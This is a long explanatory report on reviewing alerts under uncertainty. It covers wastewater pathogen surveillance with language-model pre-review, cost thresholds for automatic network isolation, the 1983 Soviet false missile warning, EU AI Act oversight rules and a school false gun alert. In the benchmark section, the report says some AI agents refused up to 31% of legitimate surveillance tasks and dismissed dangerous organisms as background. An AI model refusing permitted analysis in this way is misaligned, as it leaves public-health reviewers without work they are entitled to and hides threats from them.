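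An engineered sequence can also be in sewage for a harmless reason. SecureBio once flagged an engineered cytomegalovirus that turned out to come from vaccine development at one of the monitored sites. A mumps virus found downstream of an international airport differed from both the circulating strains and the vaccine strains used in the United States. It exactly matched a vaccine strain used abroad, so SecureBio inferred that someone had been vaccinated shortly before flying in. An analyst without a record of foreign vaccine strains could have mistaken it for a new variant.

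### What the flags turned out to be

The group's published counts show how its workload grew.

| | Read pairs | Flags | Flags per billion | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024, University of Missouri data | 35 billion | 14 | 0.4 | 13 false alarms and one engineered sequence |
| June 2024, University of California, Irvine data | 25 billion | 64 | 2.6 | Many sequencing artefacts among those checked |
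| July 2025, running total | 892 billion | 413 | 0.5 | 43 benign positives; most of the rest false alarms |

Of the 13 false alarms in the first row, eight came from gut viruses that had become attached to bacterial material during processing. The other five occurred because the databases used to screen out harmless sequences were incomplete. Reviewers could dismiss all 13 quickly. The remaining flag was a benign positive, triggered by a laboratory tool that scientists make from parts of HIV and use to insert genes into cells.

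The system normally flags a junction only after detecting it more than once. When the group made it flag every junction on first detection, the number of flags rose from 14 to about 12,000, far too many to review by hand. However, requiring a second detection means the group needs roughly twice as much sequencing to catch the same virus.

By July 2025, about 10% of flags were benign positives. Most came from laboratory contamination, primarily by viruses used to carry genes in other research at the University of Missouri laboratory that processed many of the samples. With a list of what each laboratory works with, reviewers could explain many of these flags in minutes.

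The group reported no real threat among the 413 flags. By the rule of thumb for a run of harmless cases, the chance that a similar flag is a threat could still be as high as 3/413, or 0.7%. If a review costs $1,000 and missing an engineered epidemic would cost $1 billion, a flag is worth reviewing when its chance of being real is above one in a million. A run of 413 harmless flags can't rule out a chance that high, so it is a poor reason to stop reviewing them.

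In April 2025, the Nucleic Acid Observatory (2025) announced a grant for three large sequencing runs a week. Each run can produce about 25 billion read pairs, so at the July rate the group would have about 35 flags to review every week. That is few compared with the alerts at a security centre, but for each flag a specialist may have to reconstruct the sequence and ask a laboratory about its recent work.

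### Review by language models

By March 2026, there were nearly more flags than the reviewers could handle, and the group also needed their time to improve the detector. SecureBio therefore began passing flagged sequences to language models first. The models receive the fragment, notes from the analysis software and a written rubric, and can use BLAST, which compares a sequence with large public databases. They handle the clear-cut cases, which has reduced the human workload by about 80%.

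SecureBio gave no error rate with that figure, and Tessa and Anemone (2026) gave none when they repeated the 80% three months later in *GCBR Organization Updates, June 2026*. The reduction in workload does not show that the models are accurate, because closing four out of five flags at random would reduce it by the same amount. The important measure is how often the models close a case that an expert would have pursued.

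That number would be hard to estimate even from SecureBio's own records. The 43 benign positives are the closest thing to a test set, because they contain the kind of sequence the system is meant to find. If the models classified all 43 as engineered, they could still miss about 7% of such sequences. Showing that they miss less than 1% would take about 300 examples without a mistake. Most of the 43 are also common laboratory tools, which are probably easier to identify using a database than something new.

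The closest independent evidence is *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (Bhasin, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI agents on 100 tasks from pathogen surveillance. Each agent received sequencing data and the background a human analyst would have, and had to choose its own method. The researchers tested 16 combinations of a language model and the software that runs it, and the best two answered about half of the tasks correctly. On average, the agents got 35% right when they had to characterise genetic engineering and 20% when they had to spot an anomaly without being told what to look for.

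When an agent is the first to review an unknown sequence, the kind of mistake it makes matters more than its average score. Bhasin and colleagues found that, on the anomaly tasks, the agents often dismissed a rare but dangerous organism as part of the environmental background, which would close the case before a human saw it. With engineered sequences, the agents usually noticed the engineering but got its type or location wrong, and those cases would still go to a human.

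These scores do not measure SecureBio's system, whose models start from a fragment the detector has already flagged and answer a narrower question with the help of a rubric. The benchmark also had only ten anomaly tasks, and one combination scored 52% on them. Still, the results suggest that the models' judgement is weakest on unfamiliar cases, where it is most needed.

Some combinations also refused up to 31% of the tasks. A general-purpose model may decline to analyse a sequence from a dangerous pathogen because the request looks like misuse. A surveillance system should send any refused case straight to a human, because these sequences may be the most worrying.

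*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, recommends that AI alerts complement laboratory tests, epidemiological investigation and expert review. SecureBio's process follows that advice for cases that reach a human. It is harder to tell whether the process does so for cases the models close, because the group has not described which cases they close or how anyone checks them.

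### How much of the delay comes from review?

SecureBio's fastest time from sample to notification is seven days. On 16 March 2026, its collaborator Marc Johnson of the University of Missouri notified a local public health partner of measles in a sample from 9 March. The group thinks it can cut the time to five days and, with heavy investment, eventually to three.

The group has not broken the seven days down by stage, so the share spent on review can only be guessed. In 2024 it estimated that preparing a sample, running the sequencer for just over a day and analysing the data would take about five days. If that was still true in 2026, at most two days were left for transport, review and notification. Measles is also easy to review, because the reviewer only has to confirm a match to a known virus rather than identify an unfamiliar sequence.

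An unfamiliar sequence could take much longer to review. The computing in the plasmid case took less than two hours, but someone also had to interpret the results and compare them with the laboratory's work. If experts needed four days for a difficult case, the total would rise from seven days to about eleven. If faster laboratory work cut the rest of the process to three days, a four-day review would account for more than half of the total.

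The effect of a delay depends on how fast the infection spreads. In *Updating the NAO Simulator*, Jeff Kaufman, who leads the group, revised an earlier estimate of how many people would catch a virus before the system raised an alarm. For a virus shed like SARS-CoV-2, the median rose from 0.48% to 1.2% of the monitored population in the scenario he compared. In a population of 13 million, 1.2% is 156,000 people. If infections doubled every week, a four-day review would allow about 76,000 more infections, and a seven-day review 156,000 more.

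### A contaminant before a holiday weekend

In 2025, a contractor that routinely sequenced wastewater from American cities found fragments of the SARS-CoV-2 spike protein gene together with what looked like synthetic elements. Before anyone had explained the finding, the contractor told public health leaders that it could not rule out something malicious. *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026), a white paper from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, describes the case and proposes a system called MetaBridge to help officials interpret sequencing results.

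The report arrived just before a holiday weekend. It contained technical jargon and unlabelled diagrams of how the sequences were related, but did not explain how the contractor had collected the samples or why it had tested them. The leaders had to consult experts urgently, and it took several days to establish that the sequence was a contaminant introduced during sequencing.

The finding resembles the plasmid case that Fields described the same year, but the two may not be the same event. The white paper does not name the contractor, and so many laboratories work with both SARS-CoV-2 and synthetic DNA that contamination with them could easily happen in more than one.

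The contractor's statement was probably true but of little use to the people who received it, because almost any unexplained sequence could have a malicious origin. An official needs to know how likely that is, what would settle the question and how long that would take. More usefully, the contractor could have reported that contamination was the most likely explanation, that the laboratory was checking its recent work, and that a second laboratory would have a result by a certain day.

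### Context and authority

Even a correct identification can leave an official unsure what to do. During the 2024 outbreaks of H5N1 bird flu in American dairy cows, several wastewater sites suddenly detected H5, the marker for that type of flu. According to the Center for Health Security, health departments carried out costly investigations and eventually traced the signals to milk-processing plants and water from washing farm vehicles, rather than to human infections.

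The tests had worked, and the virus was familiar. But wastewater methods could not show whether the virus came from people or animals, and scientists knew little about how much H5N1 people shed in their faeces when infected. Someone who knew which factories drained into the sewer could have suggested milk as the source much sooner. Whether the signals were false alarms depended on who received them, because they were also useful to anyone tracking the disease in cattle.

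The white paper gives four examples of how the place and type of a detection should change the response.

| Detection in the United States | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax in wastewater from Uvalde, Texas | Normal for the local environment | None specified |
| Japanese encephalitis virus in Miami | Unexpected | Investigate |
| Nipah virus in Nashville | Probably a laboratory error | Retest before acting |
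| Engineered sequences in an H5N1 genome | Potentially serious | Rapid assessment by sequence experts |

The white paper recommends turning such judgements into tiers of concern, each with a fixed set of actions, the people to notify, the person with authority to act and the speed required. It does not define the tiers, and the four examples are the closest it comes to doing so. All four involve a named pathogen, and none covers the harder scenario at the start of the paper, in which sewage from three cities contains a sequence that differs by 15% from any known influenza.

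For an unknown sequence, the tier would have to depend on evidence such as how many laboratories have found it, whether it is becoming more common and whether hospitals are seeing unexplained illness. The white paper calls for hospitals and surveillance teams to share information with each other, which would help surveillance teams learn of unexplained illness.

The Nipah example shows why a second sample is so valuable. Suppose one sample in ten million from Nashville contains Nipah virus and one in a thousand falsely appears to. Suppose also that if the virus is present, every later sample will test positive. After one positive result, the chance that the virus is present is about 1 in 10,000. A second positive raises it to about 9%, and a third to 99%.

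This calculation works only if the errors are independent. If a contaminated chemical caused the first result, the same laboratory could get the same wrong answer three times, so the second sample should go to another laboratory. Retesting must also be quick. Someone who knows that such results are usually errors may be tempted to put off the retest. The agents in the benchmark made a similar mistake when they dismissed rare, dangerous organisms as background.

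Tiered responses also depend on people who can carry them out. BioWatch, an American programme that samples city air for biological weapons, has faced criticism for more than two decades. The white paper cites earlier reviews which found that false positives had damaged state and local partners' trust and that a lack of decision protocols had hindered the response. Local officials have to know in advance whether to respond to a federal alarm by closing a building, ordering another test or waiting for instructions. Otherwise, they spend the first hours finding out who is in charge.

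### Paralysis and overreaction

According to the white paper, officials may fail to act on a detection because they do not know what it means, or they may overreact to a false alarm, wasting money and losing public trust. It describes inaction as the more pressing problem. Yet people worked hard on both the contractor's report and the H5N1 signals, neither of which turned out to be a human outbreak, and much of the criticism of BioWatch also concerns false positives.

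Paralysis is still a concern despite this record. The known cases probably overstate how common overreaction is, because people remember the investigation that follows a false alarm, while a real warning that officials ignore may never come to light, especially if the outbreak dies out on its own. But the cases do show that overreaction is a real problem, and a protocol that makes it easier to act will also make it easier to act on contaminants.

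A laboratory can report a case too early or too late. If SecureBio had sent all 413 flags to health departments as they appeared, the departments would probably have lost patience long before a real threat arrived. But waiting until it was certain could let infections grow for days. One compromise is to give the laboratory a time limit, perhaps 24 hours, to look for contamination and recover the surrounding sequence. After that, it would have to notify a named official even if it was still undecided, and estimate how likely each explanation was.

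## When should a system act before a human has confirmed the threat?

A four-day review of an unknown virus could allow tens of thousands of extra infections. The expected-cost rule assumes that no harm occurs while the expert is deciding. That assumption is even less realistic for computer networks, where a few intruders move from one machine to the next in under a minute. When waiting can cause harm, a system should sometimes act before anyone has confirmed the threat. It can often choose an action that a human can undo later.

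### The price of waiting

Let D be the extra loss when a real threat waits for review. As before, q is the probability that the event is harmful, M the cost of missing a threat, F the cost of acting on a false alarm and r the cost of a review. With a reliable reviewer, waiting costs r + qD on average, while acting at once still costs (1 − q)F. Acting at once is therefore cheaper when

q > (F − r)/(F + D)

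In the earlier example, M was $1,000,000, F was $10,000 and r was $100. If delay costs nothing, the company should shut down a suspect server without a review only when the probability of an intrusion is above 99%. If an intruder does $50,000 of damage while the alert waits, that limit falls to 9,900/60,000, or 16.5%. At that limit, the company would shut down about five harmless servers for every compromised one and lose no more than by waiting. The limit for dismissing an event rises only from 0.01% to 0.0105%.

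The delay cost, D, depends on how long the review takes and what the intruder can reach in that time. The limit for acting at once is 66% if D is $5,000, but below 2% if D is $500,000. A security centre with no night shift may therefore need a lower limit at night, when reviews take longer.

Conklin and colleagues propose, but have not yet tested, a system for submarines that adjusts to circumstances in a similar way. It escalates alerts more readily while the submarine's outside connections are active, because an attack is then more likely, and it holds back minor alerts while the crew is busy. When the submarine is deep and out of contact, the crew must settle difficult cases without help from experts on shore.

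### Provisional action

Shutting down a server to stop an intruder for an hour is expensive. The system could instead take a provisional action, a reversible step that lasts while a human decides, such as cutting the server off from the rest of the network. Suppose this hold costs h = $500 if the server is harmless, and prevents all damage during the wait. Holding first and reviewing afterwards then costs r + (1 − q)h on average.

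| Probability of harm (q) | Wait for review | Hold, then review | Full action at once | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $150 | $600 | $9,990 | Wait |
| 1% | $600 | $595 | $9,900 | Hold, barely |
| 16.5% | $8,350 | $518 | $8,350 | Hold |
| 50% | $25,100 | $350 | $5,000 | Hold |
| 99.5% | $49,850 | $103 | $50 | Full action |

Holding beats waiting when q is above h/(h + D), about 1%, and beats full action when q is below 1 − r/(F − h), about 98.9%. Without the hold, the company would have had to choose between waiting and full action, and over most of that range either could have been a costly mistake.

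The base rate limits how often a hold is worthwhile. In the first section's example, a detector raised 1,010 alerts a day, and about 1% were real. Holding on every alert would roughly break even, because needless holds would cost about $500,000 a day and the holds would prevent about the same amount in delay losses. When all the threats were new, fewer than one alert in a thousand was real. At that rate, a hold is worthwhile only if a needless one costs less than about $40.

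Isolating a computer every time it does something unfamiliar would therefore be wasteful. The system could take a less disruptive step, such as temporarily blocking one outside address, or wait for a second sign of trouble before isolating the whole machine.

### What can go wrong with a hold

These limits apply only if the hold works, is reversible and affects nothing else, and if the reviewer is always right. If the hold prevents only half of the delay loss, perhaps because the intruder has already reached another machine, it has the lowest expected loss only when q is between about 2% and 27%.

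If the hold is irreversible, it has no advantage over full action. Suppose disconnecting the server corrupts its database, so a mistake costs $10,000. A hold followed by a review then always costs $100 more than acting at once, because the company pays for a review that can no longer prevent the damage.

A cheap hold can also cause an expensive failure in another system. If isolating a harmless server has a 10% chance of causing a $50,000 failure in the payroll software that depends on it, the average cost of a mistaken hold rises from $500 to $5,500. Holding is then better than waiting only when q is above about 10%.

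Reviewer errors lower the limit for full action, as they did without a hold. If the reviewer dismisses 10% of real threats and confirms 5% of false alarms, full action beats the hold whenever q is above about 8%. The errors affect waiting and holding equally, so they do not change the choice between the two.

An operator also has to decide what happens when a hold expires. Releasing the computer automatically keeps a harmless one from staying offline because somebody forgot it, but lets an intruder back in if the analysts are late. In the simulation of Brazil's payment system, held payments went through when no analyst reached them in time. A hold should last longer than reviews usually take at the busiest time of day.

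### Four ways to combine action and review

A system can also warn people while the expert is still reviewing the case. It might send a message to the computer's owner, who can stop using the machine or explain what it is doing. In the table, w is the loss from a needless warning and e is the share of the delay loss that a warning prevents.

| Design | Average cost | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
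| Confirm, then act | r + qD | Slow threats, and actions that nobody can undo |
| Act, then review | r + (1 − q)F | Fast threats that a hold cannot stop |
| Hold, then review | r + (1 − q)h | Fast threats that a cheap, reversible step can stop |
| Warn in parallel with review | r + (1 − q)w + q(1 − e)D | Threats that people can avoid or help to explain |

Acting first and reviewing later costs more than acting with no review, unless the reviewer can undo part of the action or the organisation learns from the verdict. For instance, if a reviewer can restart a server within an hour, the cost of acting on a false alarm (F) may be much lower than the cost of a full day's shutdown.

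If a needless warning costs $20 and a warning reduces the loss from delay by 40%, warning is better than waiting when q is above about 0.1%. Isolation is better than warning when q is above about 1.6%. For a new program with a 0.5% chance of being harmful, the system should therefore message the owner and leave the computer connected.

Warnings are harder to reverse than they seem, because people act on them. A gun alert can send armed police to a student, and if a reviewer later cancels it, the cancellation may not reach everyone in time. The false alarm at Kenwood High School in Maryland illustrates this risk.

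### Gathering more evidence first

The system can often improve its estimate of q within seconds by checking other records. After each observation, it either stops and responds or collects another, a procedure statisticians call a sequential test. Abraham Wald developed the standard version in the 1940s. Under ideal conditions, it needs fewer observations on average than any other test with the same error rates.

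Each observation changes the odds that the event is harmful:

new odds = old odds × P(observation | threat) / P(observation | harmless)

Suppose an unfamiliar program has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, so the odds are 1 to 199. The system looks for a record that the IT department installed it. Assume this record is missing for 90% of intruders' programs and 10% of harmless new ones. If the record is missing, the odds rise ninefold and q becomes 4.3%, which is high enough for a hold. If the record exists, q falls to 0.06% and the alert can stay in the normal queue.

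After finding no record, the system might look for a recent login from another country. If such a login occurs in 30% of intrusions and 1% of harmless cases, finding one raises q to 58%.

A further check is worthwhile only if its result could change the response and the loss added by the delay is small enough. If the $50,000 loss builds up evenly over an hour, it grows by about $14 a second. When q is 0.5%, a ten-second database search adds an average loss of 70 cents. When q is 58%, a ten-minute phone call to the owner would add about $4,800, far more than the average cost of a needless hold, so the system should isolate the computer first and let the analyst call afterwards.

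Nobody knows exactly how often each sign will appear in a new kind of threat. But the organisation has plenty of harmless cases and can measure how often the sign appears in them, so it has to guess only one of the two frequencies in the ratio. The observations must also be independent, as with repeated tests for Nipah virus. Two security products that get their verdicts from the same faulty list count as one observation.

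### How fast do intruders move?

CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software, says that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from first access to another system, an interval it calls breakout time. The company describes this as a 65% increase in speed, which implies an average of about 48 minutes the year before. The fastest breakout it recorded took 27 seconds, and in another intrusion data theft began within four minutes.

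If CrowdStrike's average is right, a busy security centre may be too slow to confirm a threat before the intruder moves. In the earlier queueing example, an analyst who was busy 90% of the time took an average of an hour to reach a verdict. However, CrowdStrike's average covers only the attacks it observed, and does not show how many of them were fast enough to make waiting harmful.

Some criminals specialise in breaking in and pass their access to another group. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report by Mandiant, a Google-owned vendor that investigates breaches, puts the median time before this hand-off at 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The time fell largely because the first group installed the second group's malware during the initial infection. The 22 seconds therefore measure how closely the criminals cooperate, and the damage may begin much later. Help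 Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025.

Many intruders act slowly. In Mandiant's cases, the median time an intruder spent in a network before discovery rose from 11 days to 14, and in espionage cases it was 122 days. One more hour of review would make little difference after 122 days. Isolating the first suspicious machine could even help a spy, who would learn of the investigation and might still have access through other machines. Security teams therefore need separate estimates of the harm from delay for different kinds of attack, although they may not be able to tell which kind an unfamiliar attack is.

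### Has AI made attacks faster?

CrowdStrike attributes the shorter breakout time to AI. It reports that activity by attackers who use AI rose by 89%, but that figure does not measure how quickly they worked. The announcement does not compare the speed of attacks with and without AI, so it does not show how much of the change AI caused.

Kutscher is more cautious and does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches. Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. Mandiant did find malware that queries language models while it runs, and a program that used AI tools on a victim's computer to search for configuration files.

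The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, warns that such statistics reflect each company's view of the threats. Both companies also describe attacks from 2025, and AI models have improved since then. The evidence shows that attackers use AI and that some attacks are very fast, but it only weakly supports a link between the two.

### Automatic containment in practice

In May 2026, Microsoft began previewing automatic isolation in Defender for Endpoint, its security software for organisations' computers. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that the feature provisionally cuts staff workstations off from the network. An isolated computer stays connected to Defender so that analysts can examine it, and the isolation lifts after a set time. According to Microsoft's documentation, analysts can also release the computer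 earlier.

In a Microsoft case study, someone at QNET, a direct-selling company, opened a malicious file that used a legitimate Windows program to download further code. Microsoft Defender isolated the computer 128 seconds after detecting the attack. It took 102 seconds to combine alerts and decide what to do, and 26 to carry out the decision. Microsoft reports no further malicious activity on the machine.

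This is a vendor's account of one success. The isolation was quick compared with the average breakout time of 29 minutes, but the fastest intruder in CrowdStrike's data would have reached other systems well before the isolation was complete. Even automatic systems must choose between acting quickly and collecting more evidence.

Microsoft claims that its threshold for isolating computers keeps precision at 99%, so about one isolation in 100 should be wrong. Precision doesn't measure how many attacks the system misses, and Microsoft doesn't give a miss rate or explain how it calculated the 99%. If 99% were also the minimum probability of an attack for isolating any computer, it would be far stricter than the 1% minimum in the worked example. With a delay cost of $50,000, that minimum would make sense only if a needless isolation cost about $5 million.

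A vendor has good reason to be this cautious, since one mistake can affect many customers at once. But a new kind of attack is less likely to produce the high-confidence verdict that triggers isolation, so this policy probably leaves many unfamiliar threats to human analysts.

### When the wrong computers lose their connection

On 2 February 2026, software from SentinelOne, another security company, raised false alarms around the world about a harmless file because an outside file-reputation service had classified it as malicious. SentinelOne's *Elevated False Positive Alert Activity* (2026) confirms that some customers' computers lost their network connections because their settings allowed automatic quarantine. The company declared the incident resolved almost four hours after its first notice, but did not say how many computers were affected.

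One product's mistake can also spread to others. Mechdyne, an IT services company, describes how, one New Year's Day, an update to Microsoft's antivirus software misidentified a legitimate administration tool made by N-able. SentinelOne's software reacted to the update by quarantining the file and cutting computers off from the network. The affected computers simply appeared offline to users.

Mechdyne's staff could not tell at first whether this was a false alarm or an attack hidden in N-able's software. Reports from other organisations did not settle the matter, because either could affect thousands of computers at once. The staff kept the machines isolated until N-able confirmed that the file was safe. Mechdyne presents the episode as a success in its marketing, and waiting was probably sensible, but it left some employees unable to use their computers.

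Even an update to the security software can cause false alarms. N-able's *Advisory* (2026) reports that a new version of SentinelOne's program was flagging files from its older versions as malicious, which could trigger automatic responses under some settings. N-able recommended a temporary exception to suppress the false alarms and warned customers to keep it narrow.

The cost calculation assumes that each hold is a separate decision, which wasn't true in these incidents. A thousand needless isolations spread over a year might cost $500 each, but a thousand at once could stop a company from working. They may also be hard to undo. If a quarantined device has lost contact with SentinelOne's console, the instructions in SonicWall's *SentinelOne (S1): Manually Restore Network Connectivity* require someone to be at the machine. Restoring a thousand computers at half an hour each would take 500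 hours.

A company could limit the damage from a false alarm by requiring human approval for further isolations once the system has isolated, say, 20 computers within ten minutes because of the same file. But ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files for extortion, can also hit many computers at once, so the limit would delay the response when it was most urgent. It would at least let the analyst make one decision about one file instead of reviewing a thousand separate alerts.

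CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a SANS Institute warning that, in certain conditions, an attacker could use automatic containment against an organisation's own user accounts.

### The missile warning of 1983

Supporters of human confirmation often cite a false missile warning in the Soviet Union. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre of the country's early-warning satellites. The computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more, and rated the information highly reliable. Petrov's job was to assess the warning and report to his superiors, who would have had less than half an hour before the missiles arrived. He told them it was a false alarm.

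Petrov explained his reasoning in interviews years later. He expected a surprise attack to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made little sense. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it. Staff watching the satellite images could not see a launch, and ground radar had not detected any missiles, although it could not have detected any still below the horizon. Petrov later put the odds of a real attack at about even.

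Investigators concluded that the satellite system had misclassified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket engine flames. The system labeled an unfamiliar pattern as a familiar one with high confidence, so it both failed to flag the pattern as new and raised a false alarm. Petrov could question the label because he had knowledge that the computers did not use, such as what a real attack would probably look like.

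Confirmation mattered so much because nobody could recall a nuclear missile after launch. Waiting might have allowed an attack to destroy some Soviet missiles on the ground, but the Soviet Union could still have retaliated with its submarines and surviving missiles. If launching by mistake were ten times as harmful as waiting during a real attack, the rule would require a probability of attack above 91% before acting. A 50% probability would fall far short, and the radar evidence due within minutes strengthened the case for waiting.

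A provisional action would also have been dangerous. Soviet commanders could have put their forces on higher alert without launching, and lowered the alert later. But American intelligence might have noticed, and the United States might have raised its own alert level, which could have set off events that neither side could reverse.

The case is still a poor basis for a general rule. Petrov became famous because he correctly judged the warning to be false. His reasoning would have failed against a small first strike intended to destroy the Soviet leadership. Other false warnings, such as one in 1979 when training data appeared on American screens as a real attack, also ended after people checked other sensors. But none of these cases involved a real attack, so they cannot show how often human reviewers would miss one.

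Historians also disagree about how close the incident came to war. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, has argued that Soviet leaders probably would not have launched on a satellite warning alone. If he is right, Petrov was one safeguard among several. The episode supports waiting for confirmation when an action is irreversible and better evidence will arrive soon. It offers little guidance on actions that are easy to reverse, such as isolating a laptop for an hour.

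### Human oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

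Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action in advance, so a high-risk system that takes a provisional action and then submits it for review could comply if the overseers have the information and power to reverse the action. Most tools for containing computer intrusions probably fall outside the requirement anyway, because Recital 55 of the Act excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from the definition of safety components in critical infrastructure.

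It is harder to establish whether human oversight works in practice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to demanding experiments on how well oversight works. For example, a checklist could confirm that a system has a stop button, and an experiment could measure whether anyone presses it in time.

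The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which uses physical characteristics such as faces to identify people at a distance. An organisation using a high-risk system of this kind may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Requiring two people to agree makes wrongful identification less likely but missed threats more likely. In the earlier experiment with 12 security analysts, requiring both members of a pair to confirm a threat would have reduced the share of false alarms accepted from 15% for one analyst to about 2%, but increased the share of real threats missed from 21% to about 39%. Those analysts were judging computer alerts rather than faces, so the figures only illustrate the trade-off.

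The two-person check does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

The Act generally bans police from using real-time biometric identification in public places. The exceptions listed by Mishcon de Reya include searching for abduction victims and preventing an imminent threat to life. Police normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority first, but according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35*, they may begin without it when the situation is so urgent that getting it first is impossible. Under Article 5, they must then request permission within 24 hours and stop if it is refused. The law therefore lets police act before review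 in urgent cases, but the review covers permission to use the system rather than the accuracy of each match.

As of October 2026, the requirements of Article 14 do not yet apply, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them.

| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
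| AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. But providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design does not change.

A camera system that looks only for guns identifies objects rather than people, so the two-person check would not cover it.

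## Why did false gun alarms in schools get past human review?

Companies that sell gun-detecting cameras to schools usually present human review as the safeguard against false alarms. In Maryland in October 2025, reviewers recognised a false alarm within about two minutes, but armed police came anyway. Later that school year, a Florida school went into lockdown over a clarinet, apparently because the reviewers also mistook it for a gun.

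### From camera to police

The software searches video from a school's existing security cameras and labels objects such as dogs, people and possible guns. If it finds a possible gun, someone at the vendor or the school district looks at the image before anyone calls the police.

ZeroEyes, a Pennsylvania company, has its own analysts review alerts. It told Undark for the article *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* that the analysts' screens stay blank until the software identifies a gun. If the analysts agree with the software, they notify the school or the police. Omnilert, a Virginia company whose software runs in more than 600 schools, also has a monitoring team, but in Baltimore County the school district makes the final decision. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025), trained safety staff either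 validate an alert and notify the police, or cancel it. Principals and other staff receive the alerts and cancellations only "for awareness".

Undark reports a claim that less than five seconds pass between capturing an image and sending officers. In that time, a reviewer can do little more than glance at the image.

### Kenwood High School, minute by minute

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School for a ride home from football practice. He had been eating a bag of crisps.

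| Time | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly before 7:04 p.m. | The software flags an object in Allen's hand, and Omnilert's monitoring team approves the image | Omnilert's statement and the students' lawsuit |
| 7:04 | The alert goes out for review | District timeline |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a member of the county police review the alert and cancel it | District timeline |
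| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct | District timeline |
| 7:21 | Police send officers to the school | Lawsuit |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon | District timeline |

According to the lawsuit described in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), at least six police cars then pulled up, and eight officers ran toward the boys, several with guns drawn. The officers allegedly ordered all four boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, but found no weapon.

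### Findings and allegations

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education reported its findings in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, five people from the school system and ten from the police department had received the alert. The principal opened it from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The investigators noted that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the cancellation text. The principal described trying to contact safety staff and noticing the cancellation only after speaking to police, who had by then cleared the grounds.

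The district said it had trained administrators before switching the system on, but the investigators could not verify this because they received no attendance records. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises Ars Technica's reporting, reports that the principal had received no Omnilert training and had written to the resource officer that the object "might not" be a weapon.

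The four students sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the school board, the principal and police officers. International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports that the complaint puts the software's confidence in the alert at 90%. The complaint also alleges that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot more than ten minutes after the cancellation, and that the two later joked about the incident by text. No court has ruled on these claims.

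The two accounts differ most on whether the principal knew about the cancellation. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the principal overrode it (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*), but the Inspector General says the principal had not seen it. The lawsuit also alleges that the responding officers had the picture of Allen with the crisps but did not look at it before drawing their guns.

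The role of race is also disputed. Allen and his friends are Black, and his grandfather believes that this affected both the software and the decision to call the police. The Inspector General found no bias, reasoning that the software responds to a moving object and does not consider race or gender. Comparing false-alarm rates between groups of students would provide stronger evidence, because a detector can make more mistakes about some people even if race is not an input. For instance, it may have more trouble separating a dark object from a dark hand. The finding about the software also cannot show whether people would have treated four white students differently.

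### Why the cancellation did not stop the police

The alert stayed cancelled in Omnilert's system, but the principal's message to the resource officer started a second report outside it. By the time that report reached the patrol cars, it had become "a suspicious person with a weapon". It no longer mentioned that software had made the identification or that three officials had rejected it.

The superintendent at the time told CBS News, in *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, that humans have to verify an alert before police respond. This was true of the official route, but a principal who had received the alert "for awareness" could still call for help another way. The district was in effect sending out a warning in parallel with the review, and had no dependable way to withdraw it.

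The police department also had the information it needed, because one of its staff had helped to cancel the alert. Omnilert says everyone who received the alert also received the cancellation. But the resource officer called the precinct, and the officers who responded had not seen the cancellation. It came about 15 minutes before they were dispatched, which left plenty of time to tell them.

The Inspector General recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, train executive staff and police twice a year, and have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners that November.

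Charles County, also in Maryland, already sends alerts only to its security team. Its director of school safety, Jason Stoddard, argued in The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* that principals are not security experts and that alerting fewer people reduces miscommunication. But nobody else can then object if the security team wrongly cancels an alert about a real gun. A principal inside the building may also need an early warning to get students behind locked doors.

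A change in police procedure would avoid that trade-off. If the precinct had phoned the district's safety office while the cars were on their way, the officers could have learned of the cancellation without arriving any later. More training for principals would make a mistaken call less likely, but it would not help the officers who receive one.

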